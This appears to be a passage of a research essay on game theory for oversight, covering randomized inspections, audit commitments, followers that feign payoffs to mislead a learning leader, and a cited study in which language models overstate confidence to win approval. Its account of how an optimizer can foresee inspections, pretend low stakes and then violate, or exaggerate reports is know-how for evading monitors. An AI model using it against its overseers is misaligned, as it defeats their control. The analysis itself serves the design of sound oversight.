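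Randomizing does not always preserve the leader's advantage. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) studies contests in which two sides spend effort to win a prize, such as a favourable law. For any belief about the other side's effort, each side has exactly one best level of its own. The leader therefore does better by choosing that level than by randomizing, and the follower can predict the choice without observing it. As a result, any observation cost, however small, eliminates the value of commitment. An overseer that decides how many hours to spend on each case may be in a similar position.

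The result changes if the follower can spend resources to see how well the leader's effort worked. Morgan and Várdy compare this to a long jumper who sees the distance of a rival's jump but not the effort behind it. Luck also affects the distance, so the second jumper learns something by looking even if the rival's effort is predictable. If looking takes few enough resources, the leader keeps the full value of commitment. Similarly, an optimizer that can guess how much an overseer spent on a detection tool may still spend resources to find out how well it works.

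Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, attributes the loss of commitment's value in contests to the assumption that the follower sees either everything or nothing. If the follower can instead choose how precise a signal to buy, and the leader is more likely to win under simultaneous play, there is a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

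The negative result also depends on perfect rationality. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) extends the result to many standard models of competition between firms, but finds that commitment regains its value under boundedly rational solution concepts such as quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often than worse ones but sometimes make mistakes. A leader who makes mistakes is never fully predictable, so the follower can learn something by observing the leader's move. Real overseers also make mistakes, so commitment is less likely to lose all its value in practice than the theorem implies.

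### Overseers unsure whether anyone is watching

Korzhyk and colleagues model a defender that does not know whether the attacker can see its strategy. The defender commits to probabilities for its patrols, and the attacker has a chance, p_obs, of seeing them before attacking. The model gives the Stackelberg solution when p_obs is 1 and the Nash solution when it is 0. At values in between, the defender's best strategy may be neither. But if a Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy, as in many security games with one attack, it remains an equilibrium choice at every value of p_obs.

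Where the two strategies differ, a modest chance of observation can be enough to justify the Stackelberg strategy. In the earlier game with a dominated action, the leader loses 0.5 by playing b half the time, and gains 2 if this moves the follower from c to d. The follower cannot respond to a change it doesn't observe, so the mixture is worthwhile only if 2 × p_obs is at least 0.5, which requires at least a one in four chance of observation.

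The threshold is lower still in the game with three targets and two attacks. The committed coverage gives the defender −5 against an attacker that sees it and about −12.8 against one that plays as in the simultaneous game. The Nash coverage gives −12.5 in both cases, so the defender should choose the committed coverage if the attacker has more than about a 4 per cent chance of seeing it.

In the inspection game, an overseer that drops its inspection rate from 0.1 to zero saves 0.1 but loses 10 if the optimizer sees the change. It therefore does better to keep inspecting if the optimizer has more than about a 1 per cent chance of noticing. An optimizer that cannot see the rate can work this out and comply as well. The argument assumes that the overseer cannot change its rate after the optimizer has looked.

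### What could hold the overseer to its rule

In the inspection game, the overseer's payoff is 1 higher each time it skips inspecting a compliant optimizer. The rule therefore needs something that prevents skipping, penalizes the overseer for it, or makes it visible.

The law can deter the overseer from skipping scheduled inspections by fining it for each one it skips. The expected fine has to exceed the 1 that the overseer saves by skipping, so if one skipped inspection in 20 comes to light, the fine must exceed 20. This moves part of the problem to whoever checks the overseer, because checking an overseer that always obeys also takes effort and gains nothing. But confirming that an inspection took place usually takes less work than carrying it out, sometimes much less, and complainants or journalists may do some of the checking for their own reasons.

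Laws often set a minimum rather than an exact rate. In the inspection game, a minimum of 0.11 works as well as a fixed rate of 0.11, because the overseer has no reason to exceed it. A maximum of 0.5 would not help, since the overseer could still inspect as rarely as before. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier) studies leaders who can commit only to a set of actions and then choose freely within it. If the available sets divide the leader's range of actions into separate intervals, the leader's payoff lies between its payoffs under simultaneous play and full commitment. With other kinds of sets, the leader can get less than its lowest payoff in simultaneous play, so a badly designed partial commitment can be worse than none.

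A program can draw the inspection days and dispatch the inspectors, so that nobody decides each day whether an inspection is worthwhile. Pelosse describes mixed strategies in a similar way, with the leader handing its choice to a trustworthy party that operates a randomizing device. But the program binds the overseer only if editing it or switching it off requires someone else's consent, takes effect after a delay, or leaves a trace that the optimizer can see. Paying in advance can also help, because an overseer that has already hired inspectors for the year saves very little by skipping one inspection.

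Reputation can make the rule believable if the overseer faces the same optimizer for a long time, or if optimizers share information. The overseer loses 0.11 a day by following the rule, and 2 a day if the optimizer stops believing it and the two return to simultaneous play. If the overseer stops inspecting and the optimizer takes 40 days to notice, the overseer gains 4.4, then loses more than that in the first three days of simultaneous play.

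The weak point is that the optimizer can't quickly detect a lapse. One day without an inspection is little evidence, since the rule leaves 89 per cent of days uninspected. An overseer that follows the rule has about a 1 per cent chance of making no inspections in a given 40 days, so the optimizer needs weeks to tell a lapse from chance, and longer if the overseer only halves its rate. If each optimizer chooses just once and learns nothing from the others, a lapse doesn't affect how later optimizers behave, so reputation gives the overseer no reason to keep to the rule.

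Published audit records can shorten this delay. At the start of each month, the overseer could deposit a sealed list of inspection days with a third party, or publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list. A fingerprint is a short code that conceals the list but will not match an altered version. At the end of the month, the overseer reveals the list, and anyone can check that it carried out every inspection. The overseer has to add a long random string to the list before computing the fingerprint, because otherwise an optimizer could test likely lists until one matched.

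A sealed list proves that the overseer followed its plan but not that it drew the plan fairly, since an overseer could seal a list with no inspections on it. Outsiders can catch this by comparing the number of listed days with the announced rate over several months, or they can take part in the draw. The record does not have to be perfect, since even a report that was wrong a quarter of the time gave the overseer −0.29.

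### Draws that the optimizer can foresee

A credible rule still fails if the optimizer knows when each inspection will happen. This has the same effect as publishing the inspection days in advance. At an inspection rate of 0.11, the overseer gets only −9.01.

If the overseer inspects at rate p, its payoff against this optimizer is −10 + 9p. The payoff rises with p, so the best commitment is to always inspect, which gives −1. An overseer that can inspect only half the time gets −5.5.

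Partial foresight is enough to cause serious damage. Suppose the optimizer learns the day's draw with probability f and otherwise knows only the rate. When it has no foresight, it complies at any rate above 0.1. The overseer's payoff is then

(1 − f) × (−p) + f × (−10 + 9p).

At a rate of 0.1, this is −0.55 if the optimizer foresees one draw in 20 and −1 if it foresees one in 10. If it foresees more than one in 10, constant inspection is better than any random rule.

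The optimizer may also have only hints about when inspections will happen, such as the overseer's habit of inspecting less often on Fridays. It will violate on any day when the chance of inspection, given everything it knows, is below 0.1. The overseer therefore has to keep that chance above the threshold every day, not just on average. A regular timetable fails because the optimizer can predict which days will have no inspection.

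Foresight does less harm in some other games. In the earlier security game with two targets, a defender whose draws are secret gets −1.5 by guarding A three quarters of the time. If the attacker can foresee where the guard will be, the defender's best option is to always guard A, which yields −2. Even a predictable guard protects one target, so the defender can still prevent the worse attack.

### How much randomness secrecy takes

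In the inspection game, the overseer needs little randomness to be unpredictable. Inspecting each day with probability 0.11 takes about half a random bit a day on average, so a year's schedule contains about as much randomness as 183 coin tosses. The overseer can produce it with dice or a hardware device.

The overseer cannot safely stretch a few coin tosses over many days with a simple formula. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) studies a game in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. Playing the equilibrium for n rounds requires n random bits. An approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than g by changing strategy, exists only if both players have at least (1 − g)n random bits.

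Limits on computing power change this result. A pseudorandom generator expands a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random to any opponent without enough computing time. Budinich and Fortnow showed that when both players are limited to polynomial time and have far fewer than n random bits, approximate equilibria exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. No one has proved that such functions exist, since a proof would also establish that P ≠ NP. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) explains that without one-way functions, an efficient opponent can at some stage predict and exploit a player that is short of random bits.

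A pseudorandom schedule therefore depends on an assumption about what the optimizer cannot compute. That assumption is hard to rely on when the optimizer is much stronger than the overseer, and physical randomness avoids it with little extra effort.

### How large an advantage prediction takes

Game theorists have also asked how much more complex a player must be to predict a simple opponent. In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Ben-Porath (1991) represents each player as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies an action, and the next state depends on the current one and on what the other player just did. The number of states measures the machine's complexity. Each player can choose its machine at random before play, but the machine itself is deterministic.

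Suppose two players repeat a zero-sum game forever, the weaker with n states and the stronger with m. Ben-Porath proved that if m grows more slowly than exponentially in n, for example as n¹⁰⁰, the stronger player's advantage disappears as n grows. The weaker player's guaranteed average payoff approaches the value of playing the game once with mixed strategies.

The weaker player protects itself by drawing a random list of n actions and building a machine that repeats the list forever. At the start of each cycle, the opponent's machine retains nothing from earlier cycles except its current state, which is one of m. For any one starting state, the chance of beating the random list by a noticeable margin falls exponentially with n. There are only m possible starting states, so the chance that any of them does so also vanishes unless m grows exponentially with n.

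With enough states, the stronger player can overcome this defence. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) describes Ben-Porath's machine, which works through every possible n-state opponent. It plays the best response to the first candidate until a loss rules that candidate out, then moves to the next. Eventually it reaches the right one and holds the weaker player to what it could get by committing to a single action. In matching pennies, also known as odds and evens, the weaker player then loses every round except for a finite number at the beginning.

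Trying every machine, as Ben-Porath's method does, uses far more states than necessary, about 10²⁵ for n = 10. Makarov proved that beating every n-state machine at odds and evens requires roughly 2ⁿ states, and that 2ⁿ times a polynomial in n is enough. The saving comes from ignoring how the weaker machine behaves after it wins a round, since the stronger machine is designed to stop losing. For zero-sum games in general, Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* puts the sufficient number slightly above kⁿ, where k is the number of actions available to the weaker player. Neyman and Joel Spencer later showed that k can be the number of actions available to whichever player has fewer.

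An exponential advantage in number of states is smaller than it sounds, because a memory of n bits can be in 2ⁿ states. The threshold for matching pennies therefore roughly amounts to having enough memory to store n heads-or-tails choices. One kilobyte can hold more than 22 years of daily yes-or-no draws, so a weak overseer that repeats a fixed random list cannot count on this theorem for protection against a modern computer.

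Prediction also takes time. In *Recent Developments in Learning and Competition with Finite Automata*, Neyman reports that an opponent with unlimited states can predict an n-state machine if the number of rounds grows faster than n log n. He conjectures that the opponent's advantage disappears when there are far fewer rounds. A long list can therefore be safe if the overseer replaces it before the optimizer has seen it repeat.

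If the overseer makes a new, independent random draw every day, the optimizer has no fixed list to learn. Memory and computing power don't help it predict the next draw, so it has to find out the result by other means, such as reading the overseer's files or seeing an inspector's car leave the depot.

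## When the overseer misjudges the optimizer

An overseer that moves first has to know the optimizer's payoffs, while the optimizer only has to know the rule. In the inspection game, an inspection rate of 0.11 was enough to deter violations because an undetected violation was worth 1 to the optimizer. If it is worth 2, the optimizer expects 2(1 − p) − 9p, or 2 − 11p, from violating at inspection rate p, so it complies only if p is at least 2/11, or about 0.18. An overseer that has committed to 0.11 faces a violation every day and gets about −9.6. A rate of 0.2 would have prevented this and reduced the overseer's payoff by 0.2.

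The mistake does less damage without commitment. An overseer that can change its mind will inspect more once it notices the violations. In the simultaneous-play equilibrium, the overseer gets −2 whether a violation is worth 1 or 2 to the optimizer.

### Safety margins

The overseer loses far less by overestimating what an undetected violation is worth to the optimizer than by underestimating it. The table gives the overseer's payoff at four inspection rates for different values of that worth.

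| Inspection rate | Violation worth 1 | Violation worth 2 | Violation worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | −0.11 | −9.56 | −9.56 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −9.2 |
| 0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lists the usual ways for a leader to cope with not knowing the follower's payoffs. The leader can make a robust commitment, which works acceptably for every payoff within some range, or a Bayesian commitment, which gives the best average result based on a probability for each type of follower. The leader can also try to learn the payoffs from the follower's behaviour.

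Suppose a Bayesian overseer thinks that a violation is worth 2 to the optimizer with probability b and 1 otherwise. An inspection rate just above 0.1 deters only the optimizer with the smaller gain, and the overseer's average payoff is −0.1 − 9.5b. A rate just above 0.18 deters both. The higher rate is better if b exceeds about 0.9 per cent, so even a small chance of the larger gain justifies nearly doubling the inspections.

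A Bayesian overseer will still leave some risks uncovered. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a violation is worth 40 to the optimizer, deterring it in that case requires an inspection rate of 0.82. The extra inspections cost about 0.63 a day and avoid an expected loss of only about 0.09. A robust overseer that wants to deter every gain up to 40 makes them anyway. Constant inspection deters any gain, at a cost of 1. But an overseer that can inspect only 15 per cent of the time can't deter even a gain of 2.

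In a security game, erring in any direction is risky, because guarding one target more means guarding another less. In the earlier game with two targets, the defender guards A three quarters of the time because the attacker values A at 3 and B at 1. If the attacker actually values A at 5, it strikes A, and the defender gets −2 on average instead of −1.5. A defender that knows nothing about the attacker's values can play its maximin strategy, the one with the highest guaranteed average payoff, by guarding A four fifths of the time. It then loses 1.6 on average whichever target is attacked, only 0.1 more than under the best commitment with full knowledge.

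### Learning from behaviour

An overseer that doesn't know the optimizer's payoffs can commit to a series of trial rules and watch the responses. In the inspection game, it could start at a rate of 0.5 and lower the rate a little each week until it sees a violation. If the optimizer always does what is best for it that day, the first violation reveals the threshold.

An optimizer that expects the overseer to use this information has a reason to behave differently. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. If an attack succeeds, the defender loses 1 at either target, while the attacker gains 3 at A or 1 at B. If it fails, both get 0. A defender who knew these values would guard A three quarters of the time. The attacker would then be indifferent between the targets and, by the usual tie-breaking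 assumption, would attack A, the better-guarded one. The attacker would get 0.75 and the defender −0.25.

Now suppose the attacker acts as if A were worth only 1. The defender concludes that the targets are equally attractive and guards each half the time. The attacker strikes A and gets 1.5, while the defender gets −0.5. An attacker that really valued both targets at 1 could behave the same way, so the defender can't detect the pretence from the attacker's behaviour.

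Pretending lowers the attacker's payoff while the defender is learning. If the defender tests a rule that guards A 60 per cent of the time, an honest attacker strikes A and expects 1.2, while the pretender has to strike B and expects 0.6. The pretender loses 0.6 in that round but gains an extra 0.75 in every round after the defender settles on the wrong rule.

Gan and colleagues prove that in security games of this kind, an attacker that can feign any values always has an optimal pretence that leads the defender to play its own maximin strategy. The defender could have computed that strategy without any information about the attacker, so trying to learn the attacker's values has gained it nothing. The proof treats learning as a single report by the attacker and ignores any losses the attacker takes by lying while the defender learns.

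*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis to every finite game with one leader and one follower. The follower can steer the leader to any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff, by behaving as if it would respond badly to any commitment the leader might prefer. It can compute suitable fake payoffs in polynomial time. The follower can't push the leader below its maximin payoff, because the leader can secure that much however the follower responds.

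This result is less alarming in the inspection game. The overseer's maximin strategy is constant inspection, which guarantees it −6 even if the optimizer violates. At any lower inspection rate, a violation gives the overseer less than −6, so the optimizer can't steer it to an outcome with violations and a low inspection rate. Pretending to have other payoffs therefore gains the optimizer nothing as long as it keeps acting as if it had them.

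The optimizer can profit by pretending to value violations less than it does, then dropping the pretence. Suppose it behaves as if a violation were worth only 0.1, and the overseer settles on an inspection rate of 0.011. If the optimizer then starts violating every day, about 90 violations go undetected on average before an inspection catches one. The optimizer gains about 90 from these and loses 9 when it is caught. The overseer loses about 900 if it has no other way of noticing the violations. Gan and colleagues leave such switches out of their model because a change in behaviour would alert the defender. This assumption is reasonable when every attack is visible, but much less so when the overseer sees only the violations its inspections find.

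Feigned preferences can also help the overseer. Gan and colleagues describe a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the follower pretends to prefer mutual cooperation. The leader therefore commits to cooperating, and each side gets −1 instead of −2. In their simulations with random payoffs, a leader that treated the follower's behaviour as honest usually did almost as well as it would have against an honest follower. Its losses grew with the number of types the follower could imitate. Random games probably understate the danger for a real overseer, because its interests conflict with the optimizer's more systematically than they would in a random game.

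### Making pretence unprofitable

The defender in the guard example loses because it plays the best response to whatever it has learned. It can instead commit in advance to a menu of rules, one for each type of attacker it might believe it faces. Gan and colleagues suggest that a defender who concludes that both targets are worth 1 should guard A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.49. An attacker that really has those values then strikes B. An attacker pretending to have them must also strike B and gets about 0.5, less than the 0.75 it would get by being honest.

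The defender should make this adjustment only for the type that others want to imitate. If it also cut B's coverage by 0.01 when it learned the attacker's true values of 3 and 1, the attacker would strike B instead of A, and the defender would get −0.76, which is worse than the −0.5 it gets when deceived. An attacker that can fake any value can also avoid a narrow adjustment by acting as if A were worth 1.01, so the menu has to cover every value the attacker might plausibly fake.

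A menu can do better than a single Bayesian rule. In an example from Gan and colleagues, a ranger can patrol one of two conservation areas, and a poacher has one of two equally likely sets of payoffs, depending on black-market prices. If the poacher responded honestly, the ranger would average 0.25. But the first type of poacher does better by imitating the second, which cuts the ranger's average to 0. The best single rule for both types can't be manipulated this way, but it also yields 0. The best menu yields 0.2475 by steering poachers who behave like the second type toward the area where the first type doesn't want to go. This lowers the ranger's payoff against a genuine poacher of the second type by only 0.005.

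Gan and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can come close to the best menu in every game. Security games are easier. For a finite list of attacker types, they give a polynomial-time method that minimizes the worst proportional loss from deception, and under the resulting menu honesty is every type's best choice. For unknown or infinite sets of types, they propose randomizing over the responses an attacker must make to match the type it pretends to be. In the guard example, this lowers the pretender's payoff from 1.5 to 1, still more than it would get by being honest.

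As leader, the defender can also learn more slowly. In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) study a follower that knows the leader's learning method and discounts future payoffs by a factor γ < 1 per round. If the leader waits before using what it has observed, the follower has less reason to lie because the benefits arrive later. The researchers prove that a delay of about T log(T/ε) rounds, where T = 1/(1 − γ), keeps the follower within ε of its honest best response in every round.

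In the guard example, suppose one lie in one trial is enough to mislead the defender. The attacker gives up 0.6 now and gains 0.75 a round starting D rounds later. A delay of 24 rounds makes the lie unprofitable if γ is 0.9, but the delay has to be 481 rounds if γ is 0.99. No delay works against an attacker that values the distant future as much as the present.

An overseer can wait and still learn a useful amount. For security games with n targets, Haghtalab and colleagues give a method that needs roughly in proportion to n trials, while earlier methods needed about n³. It tolerates small lies because it searches for the coverage that minimizes the attacker's best payoff, and it can approach that coverage from any direction. The basic method requires the defender to know γ, but they also give a version for security games that works without this knowledge and has a weaker guarantee.

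### Approving actions by reported confidence

An overseer can also ask the optimizer for information directly. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) analyses an AI agent that must state how likely its proposed action is to succeed. The overseer commits to a rule that approves or blocks the action based on this report. The agent gains from approval but incurs a penalty equal to the squared difference between its reported probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure).

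If the penalty is the agent's only incentive, it does best to report its true probability of success. Overstating that probability by x raises the expected penalty by x². Suppose the overseer approves any action with a reported probability of at least 0.8, and approval is worth 0.01 to the agent. If the agent's true probability is 0.7, reporting 0.8 raises its expected penalty by 0.01, which the value of approval exactly offsets. The overseer therefore approves actions with a true probability as low as 0.7.

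If the overseer knows how much approval is worth, it can compensate by raising the threshold to 0.9, so that it approves only actions with a true probability of at least 0.8. Agents whose true probability lies between 0.8 and 0.9 all inaccurately report 0.9, but the overseer still approves the right actions. Lovén and colleagues prove that, as long as the threshold can move far enough, a sharp cutoff is the best rule for the overseer even though it causes the exaggeration.

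The margin again depends on the optimizer's payoffs. If approval is worth 0.04 instead of 0.01, agents will exaggerate by up to 0.2, and actions with a true probability of 0.7 will pass the threshold of 0.9. If it is worth 0.09, those actions will pass even a threshold of 1, so the overseer has to increase the penalty for inaccurate reports. The number of observations needed to detect an exaggeration of size Δ from outcomes alone grows as 1/Δ², so detecting an exaggeration half as large takes at least four times as many observations.

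Lovén and colleagues also tested the theory on language models in 540 configurations. For each task, they generated several answers and kept the one with the highest score under the combined reward. The selected answers overstated confidence as predicted, and two more families of open-weight models showed the same pattern. Selecting among finished answers shows that the reward favours exaggeration, but not how quickly a model would learn to exaggerate in training. They do prove that, for one broad class of policies, honest reporting is not a resting point of gradient-based training.

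### Rules that bind only some of the time

The penalty for inaccurate reports works because the overseer eventually learns whether the action succeeded. *Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) considers an overseer without this check. The optimizer knows something the overseer needs to know, can send any message without penalty, and wants the same decision whatever the truth is.

In one of the paper's examples, an auditor gives a bank a score between 0 and 1. The auditor's payoff is the score if the bank has high standards, and 1 minus the score if it has low standards. If 40 per cent of banks have high standards and the auditor has no other information, it gives every bank 0 and gets an average payoff of 0.6. Each bank's utility is the square root of its score, so it wants a higher score but dislikes risk.

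Under the auditor's best committed plan, a bank that reports high standards gets a score of 1 with probability one third and 0 otherwise, while a bank that reports low standards gets a score of 1/9 for certain. Both reports give the bank an expected utility of one third, so it has no reason to prefer one over the other. Honest reports raise the auditor's payoff to 0.67, but if the bank chooses its report by tossing a coin, the auditor gets only 0.56, less than it would get by ignoring the report.

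Full commitment always has this weakness in Iakovlev's model. If one message leads to a better decision for the optimizer than another, the optimizer sends that message whatever the truth is. If all messages are equally good, it can send them at random, and the overseer has to carry out its plan anyway. Either way, the overseer can't be sure of doing better than it would with no information. An overseer with no commitment gets no better guarantee, since it will ignore random messages.

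Iakovlev's remedy is a plan that binds the overseer only with probability χ. The rest of the time, the overseer can choose the best decision given what it learns from the message. Iakovlev suggests thinking of χ as the share of cases that an algorithm decides, with people deciding the others.

Take two possible states, low and high, and an optimizer that always wants a higher action between 0 and 1. A free overseer chooses 0 if it is certain that the state is low, 1 if it is certain that the state is high, and something in between if it is unsure. The plan is to choose 0 after the message "low" and 1 after the message "high", and it binds with probability 1/2. Let a(low) and a(high) be the free overseer's actions after each message. The optimizer's expected payoffs are then

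"low": ½ × 0 + ½ × a(low)

"high": ½ × 1 + ½ × a(high).

If the optimizer sometimes sends each message, these payoffs must be equal, so a(low) − a(high) = 1. This is possible only if a(low) is 1 and a(high) is 0. The free overseer must therefore be certain that the state is high when the message is "low" and low when the message is "high". The optimizer always reports the opposite of the truth, so the overseer can infer the state from the reports.

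Random messages no longer work for the optimizer. If the messages carried no information, a free overseer would treat them alike, and the plan would make "high" strictly better for the optimizer, so it would stop sending "low".

At this level of commitment, the overseer does worse by getting the information than by ignoring it, because the plan requires exactly the wrong decision whenever the overseer has to follow it. Suppose the truth is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the overseer's loss is the squared distance between its action and the truth. The overseer loses 0.5 on average under this plan, but only 0.25 if it ignores the messages and always chooses 0.5.

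The overseer can reduce this loss by committing more often to a milder plan. The gap between the two planned actions has to be (1 − χ)/χ, which is 1 at χ = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at χ = 0.99. With the smaller gap, the messages are just as informative and the plan distorts decisions very little. With two states and some further conditions, Iakovlev proves that the guaranteed payoff can come arbitrarily close to the best payoff under full commitment. This result is useful only if full commitment can improve on having no information. It can't in the example with squared losses, because the overseer gains nothing by offering lotteries like the auditor's.

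The overseer also has to set the gap correctly, which again requires knowing the optimizer's payoffs. If the gap is slightly too small, the messages become slightly less informative, but if it is slightly too large, the optimizer always sends the message whose planned action it prefers, and the overseer learns nothing from its messages.

With more than two states, the overseer generally can't guarantee as much. Under Iakovlev's conditions, its best option is to ask a single yes-or-no question. In an example with three types of insurance applicant, the insurer gets about 0.21 without information, is guaranteed about 0.23 with partial commitment, and could get about 0.27 with full commitment if applicants were honest.

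All of these guarantees exclude equilibria in which the optimizer sends the same message in every state. Iakovlev acknowledges that no plan of this kind can eliminate those equilibria, and justifies excluding them partly with laboratory evidence that people avoid such strategies. A capable optimizer may not avoid them. In the example with χ = 1/2, suppose the two states are equally likely and an uninformed overseer chooses 0.5. An optimizer that always says "high" gets ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75, compared with 0.5 in the informative equilibrium. Occasional discretion can therefore make random reports unprofitable, but it doesn't protect an overseer from an optimizer that gives the same answer every time.

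In this model, discretion is valuable only because it affects the optimizer's messages. Outside the model, discretion can also let officials use knowledge that a rule leaves out. This issue arises with pollution inspectors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Keeping the optimizer unsure

Some overseers deliberately leave the optimizer uncertain about how they will judge it. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they did not know which part the examination would cover. They also cite a 2004 proposal to make the assessment of English hospitals more random, after hospitals learned to game published performance targets.

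In one model, an agent divides its effort between two tasks and knows which is easier for it. The principal wants both tasks done but doesn't know which one the agent finds easier. If the principal announces how much it will pay for each task, the agent puts too much effort into the easier one. The principal can instead commit to choosing at random between two pay formulas, each favouring a different task, and reveal the choice only after the agent has done the work.

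A simplified version shows why this helps. Suppose an agent has eight hours and produces 1.2 units an hour on the easier task and 1 on the harder one. If both tasks pay the same per unit, it spends all eight hours on the easier one. Now suppose a coin toss will decide which task the principal pays for. An agent whose utility is the square root of its pay will spend about 4.4 hours on the easier task and 3.6 on the harder one, to avoid earning nothing. An agent that cares only about its average pay will still spend all eight hours on the easier task.

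Uncertainty about the pay formula makes the job less attractive, so the principal has to pay more. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent contract is better than a random formula if the agent has no private information or isn't risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, or if the principal doesn't value balance between the tasks enough. Random formulas beat every transparent scheme in their model if, for example, the agent only slightly prefers one task to the other. The principal doesn't need to commit to choosing at random, since choosing the formula freely after the work is done has a similar effect.

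*Opaque Contracts* (2023) finds that, in a wide class of problems, the value of opacity shrinks to zero as agents become more risk-averse, because a lottery over pay adds risk that the principal has to compensate them for. In the model of Ederer and colleagues, by contrast, more risk aversion tends to make opacity more attractive. The results probably differ because Ederer and colleagues allow only pay formulas that are linear in performance, while *Opaque Contracts* compares opacity with the best transparent contracts of the standard theory. An overseer that can design a more flexible transparent rule may therefore gain less from opacity.

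An overseer that hides its whole rule, rather than only the outcome of a random draw, may give up the advantage of moving first. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) models a firm that uses an algorithm to decide whom to hire. If the algorithm is secret, the applicants in effect move first, and the firm responds to what they did. The paper finds that publishing the algorithm can make its predictions more accurate, even though some applicants will game it.

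Secrecy also makes the overseer harder to check. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) note that organizations often justify secret decision rules by the risk of gaming, but the same secrecy can hide bias, careless design or self-interest. They therefore treat the decision-maker as an agent of the public, whose own incentives need scrutiny. They propose first disclosing the rule's error rates, broken down by type of error and by social group, because these figures don't help anyone game the rule. If the disparities were large, the decision-maker would have to disclose further details unless it could justify keeping them secret. Some audiences could receive more detail than others, so that the public could check a rule without the people subject to it learning how to get around it.

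## Who counts as first when both sides revise or predict each other

A party leads if the other side adapts to its choice, whether or not it acts earlier. A firm with a secret hiring algorithm therefore follows its applicants, even if it finished the algorithm before anyone applied.

The distinction matters in strategic classification, the study of algorithms that judge people who can change their data to get a better result. Loan applicants, for example, might sign up for many credit cards to raise their credit scores. Researchers usually assume that the algorithm's owner leads. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the standard setup as one in which the leader knows that the followers will act immediately after it does, and on what basis they will decide. Zrnic and colleagues instead let both sides learn gradually, which is how the roles can reverse in their spam-filter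 example.

### How speed sets the order of play

In their model, the overseer chooses a prediction rule θ, such as the settings of a spam filter. The agents choose μ, which summarizes how they alter their data. The overseer's loss is L(μ, θ) and the agents' loss is R(μ, θ). Each side has a single best response to the other, written μ_BR(θ) for the agents and θ_BR(μ) for the overseer. An overseer that leads wants the rule θ* that minimizes L(μ_BR(θ), θ). Agents that lead want the μ* that minimizes R(μ, θ_BR(μ)).

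The agents revise at a fixed pace, and the overseer decides whether to revise more slowly or more quickly than they do. In each epoch, the slower side updates once, then the faster side updates τ times.

A slower overseer doesn't know in advance how the agents will respond, so it learns by trial. In each epoch it deploys its current rule with a small random change, measures its loss after the agents have adapted, and moves the rule away from changes that led to high losses. Suppose that the agents adapt well within each epoch and that the overseer's loss as leader is a convex function of θ. Zrnic and colleagues prove that after T epochs, the overseer's average expected loss exceeds its loss at θ* by at most

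C√d / T^(1/4),

where d is the number of parameters in the rule and C is a constant. The excess shrinks to zero, but halving the bound takes 16 times as many epochs. The epochs themselves can stay fairly short if the agents improve steadily by gradient descent and start each epoch where they left off.

A faster overseer retrains until its rule is close to θ_BR(μ) before the agents move again. As τ and then T grow, the average losses approach R(μ*, θ_BR(μ*)) for the agents and L(μ*, θ_BR(μ*)) for the overseer, which are the losses when the agents lead. This half of the theorem assumes that the agents learn to account for the retraining when they choose μ, so it doesn't cover spammers who only react to last week's filter.

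Some people do anticipate retraining. Zrnic and colleagues cite a study of ride-sharing drivers who occasionally logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to react to the apparent shortage, and came back once fares had surged. The drivers could lead because the platform adjusted its prices quickly.

### Why an overseer may prefer to follow

Zrnic and colleagues work out a linear regression example in which both sides can do better if the agents lead. In a simple version, the overseer predicts an outcome from one feature, and the outcome equals the feature plus some noise. The feature has mean 0 and variance 1. Every agent wants a high prediction and can add up to 2 to its feature. If the agents add μ and the overseer gives the feature weight θ, the agents raise their predictions by μθ. The overseer's loss, apart from the unavoidable noise, is

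½(1 − θ)² + ½(μθ)².

If the overseer leads, the agents add the full 2 in response to any positive weight. The overseer's best weight is then 0.2, which gives it a loss of 0.4 and raises predictions by 0.4. If the agents lead, they know that the overseer will respond to an addition of μ with a weight of 1/(1 + μ²). Their gain, μ/(1 + μ²), is largest at μ = 1, so they add 1 instead of 2. The overseer then sets the weight at 0.5 and loses 0.25, and predictions rise by 0.5, so both sides do better than when the overseer leads. If the agents can add at most 1, the order makes no difference.

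This is consistent with the theorem that a leader can always match its simultaneous-play payoff. A weight of 0.2 and a shift of 2 are best responses to each other, so the overseer also loses 0.4 in simultaneous play. The theorem compares leading with simultaneous play, and following can be better than both. Choosing the weight at random wouldn't help the overseer, because the agents would respond to its average and the variation would add to the squared errors.

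The second example is logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a case belongs to the positive class. Agents in the negative class can shift their features by up to a distance B to look positive. Zrnic and colleagues prove that, whatever the original data, neither side does worse when the agents lead, and that in some cases both do strictly better. The overseer does no worse by following because the agents' best response to any classifier is also the shift that raises its loss most. An overseer that leads therefore gets the minimum over θ of its worst-case loss, while one that follows only has to minimize its loss against one particular shift, and that minimum can't be higher.

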